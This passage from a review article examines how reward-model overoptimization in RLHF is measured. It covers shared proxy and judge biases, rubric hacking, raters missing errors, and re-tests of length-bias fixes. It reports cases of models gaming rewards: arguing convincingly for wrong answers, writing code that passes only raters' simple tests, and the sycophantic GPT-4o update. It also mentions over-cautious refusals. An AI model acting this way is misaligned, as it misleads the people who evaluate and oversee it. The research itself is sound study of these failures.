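Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the shared bias and the private error each have a variance of 0.5. The variance of $P$ is then 2, and the chosen answer's proxy score is 2.50 above average. Quality accounts for half of this, or 1.25, and the shared bias and private error account for about 0.62 each. The gold score includes both quality and the shared bias, so the measured gain is 1.87, which is 50% more than the true gain. The gold model's own error $E_G$ has no effect on average, because the selection doesn't depend on it.

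The first fix is an ensemble that averages five proxies with independent private errors, which cuts the variance of the private error from 0.5 to 0.1. All five proxies have the shared bias, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The second fix is a debiased reward model that removes $S$ from the proxy and changes nothing else. The last row of the table shows a harmful change, which makes the proxy's shared bias 1.5 times as strong.

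| Reward model | Proxy gain | Gold gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.23 | 2.09 | 1.40 |
| Shared bias removed | 2.16 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Shared bias 1.5 times as strong | 2.86 | 1.91 | 1.09 |

Removing the shared bias gives the best answers but lowers the gold gain by 0.43 compared with no fix, so researchers who relied on the gold model would reject it as harmful. They would prefer the change in the last row to no fix, even though that change makes the answers worse.

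The gold model correctly ranks the ensemble against using no fix. As long as the proxy contains the shared bias at full strength, the gold gain is exactly 1.5 times the true gain, so a fix that reduces only private error raises both. The ranking fails when a fix changes how strongly the proxy responds to the shared bias, as debiased reward models and length penalties are designed to do.

Measuring the gap between the proxy and gold scores doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a fix for training against lists of criteria, scores each policy with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a growing gap as the sign of reward hacking and argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove that growth. This is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every policy's score. But a preference for long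 answers adds more as the answers get longer, and if both judges have it, the extra credit they both give cancels out of the gap. In the example, the proxy overstates the unfixed policy's true gain by 1.25, but only about 0.6 of this shows up in the gap. *Rubric Dropout* notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

The numbers depend on the example's assumptions. Real errors aren't independent of quality, and a real debiasing method usually loses some useful information along with the bias. In this example, the method could lose some information and still beat the unfixed proxy, because the private error's variance would have to double to 1 before the debiased proxy's true gain fell to the unfixed proxy's 1.25. The example also leaves out the downturn in the overoptimization curve, since more selection always improves quality when the parts are normally distributed. In practice, a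 feature such as length can start to lower quality when a policy increases it enough. The scores of a gold model that overrates the feature would then show the decline late or not at all.

### Errors that every ensemble member makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. For two of the tasks, dialogue and summarizing Reddit posts, they trained the reward models on human preferences rather than labels from a gold model.

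The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On the summarization task, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining scored its top choice higher than models with different pretraining did, and using larger models didn't eliminate this gap. An evaluator that shares the proxy's pretraining will therefore tend to overrate the answers the proxy selects.

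Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarization test, the pretraining ensembles won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, the fine-tuning ensembles won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3% on average. Coste and colleagues used fine-tuning ensembles, whose members differed only in the seed used after pretraining.

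Even the more diverse ensembles had errors that all members shared, and training amplified them:

- In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% under the ensemble, although it was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- On a third task, which rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

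The rise in lists is the hardest to anticipate, because the training data contain no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for answers that resemble the training data, but all members can extrapolate in the same way for answers that don't. If they all give a strange answer a high score, neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal a problem, and neither will a gold model that extrapolates in the same way.

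"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested whether a gold evaluator shares the proxies' errors by scoring policies with two evaluators. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and the other was PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen those data and was prompted to judge which answer was better. Ensembles beat single reward models under both evaluators. But when reinforcement learning moved the policy far from its starting point, PaLM-2's scores showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew. T5-XXL had been more accurate than any of the proxies on held-out comparisons, at 79.5% for Reddit summaries, but that accuracy on familiar answers didn't prevent it from overrating the optimized ones.

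This suggests that training the evaluator on the proxy's preference data hides part of the overoptimization. It is the closest these experiments come to measuring a shared bias, but it doesn't show how large that bias is, because PaLM-2 has its own biases and no humans rated the same answers.

### A stronger panel of judges

Some recent training replaces the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and an LLM verifier that checks which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training verifier with a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier in separate runs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about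 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o mini agreed less often.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked how many of them all three panel judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria and prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight in the rubric. $N$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

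With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

The rate could rise even if the policy wasn't exploiting the verifier more, because once the policy has learned the criteria it can really satisfy, a larger share of any new credits will be mistakes. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, point to a real decline under the weak verifier. The policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong verifier it was still rising at the end.

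The panel is a better evaluator than a gold model that also labeled the proxy's training data, because the verifier was not trained on the panel's judgments. The panel and the verifier can still make the same mistakes. Both verifiers come from OpenAI, as does one of the panel's three judges, GPT-5.4. An error counts toward the exploitation rate only if all three judges reject the criterion, so the rate omits any mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds and don't rule out failures common to the panel and the verifiers.

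The rubric itself contained a larger shared error. On medical questions with the strong verifier, the panel of three judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. When the same judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

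A stronger judge can't correct this if it uses the same rubric, which mostly rewards added content and puts little weight on avoiding false or irrelevant claims. The judges without the rubric could also be wrong, but they chose the model that wrote less, so a preference for longer answers can't explain their verdict.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no outside judge. They let the policy see the rubric, collected its answers, and calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria during training, the probabilities of those answers with and without the rubric move closer together. The measure's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97 in each run, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. Because it relies on the rubric,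 it can't detect whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

### When the judge helped produce the training signal

A language model that judges the results may also have written or labeled the training data. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. It can affect a comparison between two policies if one has learned to write more like the judge, for example from demonstrations the judge wrote. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong judge's answers may really be better than other models' answers.

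Li and colleagues (2025) described a broader problem called preference leakage, which arises when the model that generates training data and the model that judges the results are related. The two may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The study found that judges favored models trained on data from a related model. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize its own writing, because the trained model has picked up some of the patterns the judge favors.

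An evaluator can also share the proxy's errors through preference labels. Kim and Seo compared their hand-written reward with reward models including UltraRM-13B, which was trained largely on GPT-4's judgments. The benchmarks they used for the comparison also relied on GPT-4 as the judge. A policy optimized against UltraRM-13B therefore indirectly learned the preferences of its judge. This could favor UltraRM-13B over a reward that doesn't use GPT-4's preferences, which makes the strong results of the hand-written reward more notable.

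In the earlier example, suppose the judge's own error $E_G$ has a variance of 0.5. If the proxy learned from unrelated labels, the gain measured by the judge is 1.87 and the true gain is 1.25. If the judge instead labels the proxy's training data, and the proxy also learns the judge's error, the variance of the proxy score rises to 2.5. The measured gain then rises to 2.23, but the true gain falls to 1.12.

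### What a gold score can establish

The gold method remains useful because it allows experiments too large to run with human evaluators. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring all 12.5 million took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips.

A gold model with public weights also gives the same answer the same score every time, for anyone who runs it. Yang and colleagues could reuse Coste and colleagues' evaluator, whereas the developer of a commercial judge may withdraw it. Using open models, Coste and colleagues also reproduced the main patterns in Gao and colleagues' results, which suggests that this kind of overoptimization isn't peculiar to GPT-3.

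When an experiment measures how much of a known goal a policy achieves with access only to an imperfect copy of that goal, the gold score is correct by definition because it is the goal. Such an experiment can show that an ensemble reduces the damage from proxy errors that the gold model doesn't share, or that one training method exploits these errors less than another. To show that people would prefer the answers, it would need an evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's, such as human raters or a model trained on different judgments.

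Gold models are good at catching severe failures. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a policy trained too long against its proxy was asked for a company that gives back to the community, and it repeated phrases about ensuring quality, compliance and integrity. The text scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model. A fluent, well-organized answer with a false claim is harder to catch, because a gold model trained on people's or GPT-4's choices may have learned to reward fluency and miss the error.

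## Human raters as the check

When an LLM judge and a gold reward model disagree about a fix, researchers can ask people to decide. This works best when the disagreement is about something raters can easily see, such as padding or needless bold text. Factual errors are harder to judge because finding them often takes more time and knowledge than raters have. The reward model used in training also learned from people's choices, so a mistake that people make consistently is likely to appear in that model, in evaluators trained on similar choices and in the human check.

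Human raters have one advantage over automatic evaluators. Reward models often exaggerate the preferences they learn, as Singhal and colleagues found for length. Human votes don't contain this exaggeration, but they still reflect the original preference.

### How much of a human preference is length

Stiennon and colleagues checked their own labelers' votes for an effect of length. They had kept only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the references. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the labelers' choices:

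$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \phi\,\log\frac{\mathrm{len}(A)}{\mathrm{len}(B)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of each policy and $\phi$ is how much the labelers favor length. As with the length-controlled win rate, dropping the last term gives the preference at equal length.

This correction lowered the preference for the largest policy's summaries over the references by the 5 points mentioned earlier, to 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that policy and a same-sized model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Most of the gain from human feedback therefore remained, and some of the third explained by length may also be real improvement. When labelers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, the policy trained with human feedback did better on all four, especially coverage,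 which is easier to achieve in a longer summary.

Another option is to change the question that raters answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one had to imagine that each writer had been limited to the length of their summary, and then say which writer had used the tokens better. Length had no significant effect on their ratings, so the ratings did not need a statistical correction for it.

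The labelers' training also matters. In an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. The labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). But the training data alone took thousands of hours of labeling. Labelers may also agree less often on optimized answers. Two labelers agreed about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the model trained by imitation and about 60% on pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, though the second figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the drop could be noise.

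### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied answers that are harder to check than a summary of a Reddit post, including product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller ones. A policy could therefore improve its overall score by refusing less often, even if it made more factual errors.

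In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

The results for cautious answers are the most worrying for anyone who uses crowdworkers to check a fix. Crowdworkers thought these answers had more factual errors than answers written without a style instruction, while Hosking and colleagues found that they had fewer. Collecting more crowdworker votes would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

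Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a lot of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same quality rating. This fits the idea that RLHF increases assertiveness, but Llama 2 13B is only one model and differs from the others in many ways. If RLHF does increase assertiveness, crowdworkers as well as an LLM judge could prefer a policy that a fix has made more confident and less accurate, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

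### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Hosking and colleagues changed the style of answers with instructions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training produces the same problem, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a policy read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

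The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters judged answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing whether the policy that produced them had gone through RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model based on human ratings of such arguments and another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

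| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, raters judged more than half of these wrong answers to be correct.

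Limited time probably explains much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater could check only a few of the claims in an argument. After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing.

Programming raters relied on tests they wrote themselves. In a pilot study, they usually wrote two or three simple ones. To imitate this, training rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3%, but the rater rejected it after the first test.

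Wen and colleagues also found that the raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with the training reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), a sign that the raters and the reward shared biases. The verdicts of two raters correlated with each other at 0.63. When Wen and colleagues trained a policy on correctness itself, its correctness improved, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

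### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that flaws in the training caused much of this result. They found that the code cut the QuALITY passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

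They then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in this setting, because removing the text again did not bring the hacking back. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

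Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text.

The critique weakens the study as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people. It has less bearing on the raters' performance. They had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers after training, whatever caused the policy to write them. Researchers who measured a fix by human approval under similar time limits could report a gain of 6 to 14 points with almost no change in correctness.

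### Style control for public votes

Chatbot Arena collects far more human votes than any single paper could, but its voters choose their own prompts and have no instructions about what makes an answer better. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, estimated how much their votes depended on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a Bradley-Terry regression with four added features: answer length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, the regression uses

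$$\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the feature's values in the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 before normalization if the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 if they have 20 and 40.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so one extra unit on the normalized scale gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold were between 0.019 and 0.031, each worth less than one percentage point. But without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the regression can't cleanly separate the two effects.

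Controlling for style changed some models' ranks considerably. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled | Hard prompts, original → both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
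| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

Without the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, the smaller versions of two leading models, ranked as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a fix for overoptimization had produced the same rise in rank, researchers might have mistaken that rise for a large improvement in quality.

Unlike the length-controlled win rate, the method can estimate the effect of length even for a model that writes long answers to every prompt, because all models share the same style coefficients. But it is still observational, and LMSYS notes that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better.

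The list of features is also incomplete. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Arena's *Sentiment Control* cautions that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with public weights. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, reported an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but it was not the model people could download.

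The arena's operator, by then called LMArena, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons with other models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that it was changing its leaderboard policies. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had labeled the variant as experimental.

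In the published comparisons, the customized version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reports that the public version scored below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it.

Part of the variant's lead may have come from style that voters overrated. But the two versions could also have differed in content, and neither the arena scores nor the published votes record whether the answers were correct. The episode is clearer evidence that a developer can optimize a model for the people who evaluate it. Once a developer has done so, a high score from them is weaker evidence of how good the model would be for other uses.

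### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports what each pre-launch check had shown.

OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as math, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned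 about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user test was a weak check because it resembled part of the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training makes the model more agreeable, and this shows up as an improvement in the test. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first announcement, quoted in the company forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

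One remedy OpenAI planned in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to let more users test models and give feedback before launch. More feedback of the same kind would probably have supported the launch again. In its later post, OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy and more weight for expert testers' impressions, both of which could contradict users' ratings.

### Conditions for a useful human study

A human study can detect this kind of false gain if it measures how often raters are wrong about each policy. Let $c$ be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

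$$\text{approval} = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 55.5%. If a fix makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that their approval rate $f$ rises to 65%, overall approval rises to 67.5% with no change in correctness. Researchers who assumed that $f$ was still 41% would calculate that 91% of the answers were now correct.

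Researchers can avoid this mistake by having experts check a sample of each policy's answers and estimating $s$ and $f$ separately for each policy. With 100 wrong answers from a policy, the standard error of $f$ is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 41% to 65%.

The experts need enough time and access to the sources. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant skills, but ten minutes and a few tests of their own weren't enough. QuALITY's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. For open-ended questions, an expert may also need to look up claims, which a rater who sees only the prompt and two answers can't do.

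One group of raters should judge which answers they prefer, and another should judge whether the answers are correct. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factual. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as containing more factual errors. Raters may therefore report errors that aren't there in answers they dislike and overlook real errors in answers they like.

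Raters also shouldn't know which policy wrote an answer. Wen and colleagues hid this and showed each rater a question only once, so that nobody could use what they learned from one policy's answer to judge the other's. Hiding the policy's name may not be enough when a fix gives answers a recognizable style, such as a bold heading in every reply. Researchers can remove such formatting before raters check the answers for correctness.

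Raters' standards can change during a long study. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an unchanged model and the reference summaries in most batches. Because the model stayed the same, a shift in raters' preferences on these comparisons would have indicated a change in the raters.

Asking raters for their reasons also helps. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised when labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary published with it, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their lead from 0.69 to 0.14. The researchers then read the labelers' explanations for the 20 comparisons with the widest margins. The labelers had good reasons for their choice, since the published summary left out a key point in 13 of the comparisons and included information that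 wasn't in the article in 10.

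## Reported gains that shrank, reversed or held on re-evaluation

Most re-evaluations of published fixes appear in papers that propose a new fix and train older ones as baselines. Researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so a poor result for an older fix may only mean that it was reimplemented badly. Most of the fixes that other groups have retested are meant to reduce length bias.

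### Length-balanced data

One simple fix changes only the training data, balancing it so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every length difference. Length alone then no longer predicts the label. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) used this method as a baseline in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They balanced WebGPT's comparisons in bins of 10 tokens, trained a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, and then trained a policy with PPO. They did the same with *ODIN*'s two-output reward model and with their own adaptive method. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, which averaged 261 tokens.

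| Policy | Mean tokens | Win / tie / loss | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 198 | 0.16 / 0.34 / 0.50 | 33% |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 0.25 / 0.30 / 0.45 | 40% |
| *ODIN* | 206 | 0.28 / 0.41 / 0.31 | 48.5% |
| Adaptive method | 228 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.28 | 54.5% |

On the audit set, balancing lowered the rank correlation between reward and length as intended, from 0.51 to −0.11, although accuracy also fell, from 62.2% to 59.1%. But the resulting policy clearly lost to the unmodified one, with a gap of 0.20 between wins and losses. Bu and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, but a gap that large exceeds two standard errors with only about 70 prompts.

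A judge that favors longer answers could produce this loss even if the answers were equal in quality. The balanced policy's answers were slightly less than half as long as its opponent's, so length bias would explain the loss if each doubling of length added about 0.38 to the log-odds of a win. In Soumik's test, the increase was 0.64 for Llama 3.3 but close to zero for GPT-4o, which makes length bias an unlikely explanation here.

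More likely, the short answers left out useful content. Bu and colleagues split the prompts by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer in the original data. The balanced policy won 20% of comparisons and lost 56% where people had chosen the longer answer, and won 30% and lost 34% where they had chosen the shorter one. A single human choice is a noisy sign of how long an answer should be, but the difference fits this explanation. The balanced policy, with much shorter answers, still did better against the unmodified policy than the starting model did, so it probably kept some of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

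### *ODIN* in three later studies

Chen and colleagues reported that policies trained with *ODIN* had higher win scores than other policies with answers of similar length, according to both GPT-4 and human raters. In Bu and colleagues' test, *ODIN* won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. This difference is too small to interpret, since a gap of 3 percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 2,600 prompts.

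This result doesn't contradict the original claim, because *ODIN*'s answers were 21% shorter than the unmodified policy's and almost as likely to win. *ODIN* might well have come out ahead at equal length. As with balanced data, the outcome depended on the prompt. *ODIN* lost by 0.40 to 0.26 on prompts where people had chosen the longer answer, and won by 0.30 to 0.22 where they had chosen the shorter one.

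Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), as cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found a much worse result. The policy trained with *ODIN* had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and 16.97% for the starting model. Training with *ODIN* therefore made the policy worse than it was at the start. An ineffective fix alone would not explain that drop, which suggests either that the reward model had lost much of its ability to measure quality or that something had gone wrong in training.

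In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) found small gains. They compared four reward models, including their own FiMi-RM, using best-of-8 selection and DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, with mean token counts in parentheses.

| Setting | Ordinary reward model | Length penalty | *ODIN* | FiMi-RM |
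|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, best-of-8 | 68.3 (148) | 69.2 (144) | 71.4 (115) | 72.6 (125) |
| Gemma 2 9B, best-of-8 | 62.9 (179) | 62.7 (158) | 63.5 (168) | 66.7 (123) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 58.6 (254) | 57.7 (227) | 58.9 (244) | 62.2 (174) |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 57.4 (267) | 57.8 (250) | 58.0 (214) | 59.5 (189) |

*ODIN* beat the ordinary reward model in all four settings, by 3.1 points in the first and about half a point in the others. A win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can have a standard error of 1.8 points, so the half-point gains could easily be noise, and even the 3.1-point gain is uncertain.

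Differences in batch size could explain part of this disagreement. *ODIN*'s loss penalizes the correlation between reward and length within each training batch, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of it. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 comparisons, and *RRM* (2024), which retrained *ODIN* on Gemma 2 9B, kept that size to make the correlation stable. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 16 for all their reward models. When there is no real length bias, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.18 over the 32 answers in a batch of 16, compared with 0.06 over the 256 answers in a batch of 128. Because the loss uses the absolute value of the correlation, these chance fluctuations produce a penalty even after the bias is gone.

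Bu and colleagues' implementation of *ODIN* also gave inconsistent results. With Vicuna-7B, it reduced the correlation with length from 0.51 to −0.07 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 in the original paper. With the larger Vicuna-13B, the correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. Chen and colleagues had chosen among three learning rates by validation accuracy, whereas Bu and colleagues used one learning rate for every method. *ODIN* may therefore need tuning that the later studies didn't give it. That would help explain the weak results, but it would also make the method's benefits less dependable for anyone who adopts it.

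### Length penalties

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Park and colleagues (2024) put a length penalty in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. When the preferred answer is the longer one, the last term is positive and already accounts for part of the preference, so training raises that answer's probability by less. At the optimum, this is the same as subtracting $\alpha$ per token from the reward.

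At one setting, the win rate on summarization fell from about 0.56 without the penalty to 0.45 with it. Park and colleagues disagree with later reviewers about whether the drop is significant. Lamparth and colleagues count the paper among five, of the 30 they survey, in which true reward falls in some setting. A drop of 0.11 is two standard errors if each win rate comes from about 165 independent comparisons, but the largest drop across several settings will sometimes be this large by chance. A judge that favors longer summaries would also exaggerate the loss. The result justifies testing the penalty again at that setting but doesn't establish that the penalty harms summaries.

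*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested Park and colleagues' method and a penalty subtracted directly from the reward in iterative DPO. Both reduced length only to a limited extent, and less than the paper's own method did. This may be because each round of training can reintroduce a preference for length through newly labeled answers.

Results for the direct penalty vary just as much. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the penalty changed the length-controlled win rate by less than a point in each setting. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found it a simple but effective baseline for DPO. In a third test, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues used the penalty with PPO on three models. The penalized policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, which they attributed to over-cautious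 refusals.

These studies used different penalties under the same name. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from every reward model's scores. One reward model's scores may span 2 points and another's 20, so the same penalty can be too strong for the first and have almost no effect on the second. A failed test of one coefficient is therefore weak evidence about the penalty at other strengths.

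### Post-hoc calibration and its original gains

Huang and colleagues proposed a way to set the correction automatically, without retraining the reward model. They assumed that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

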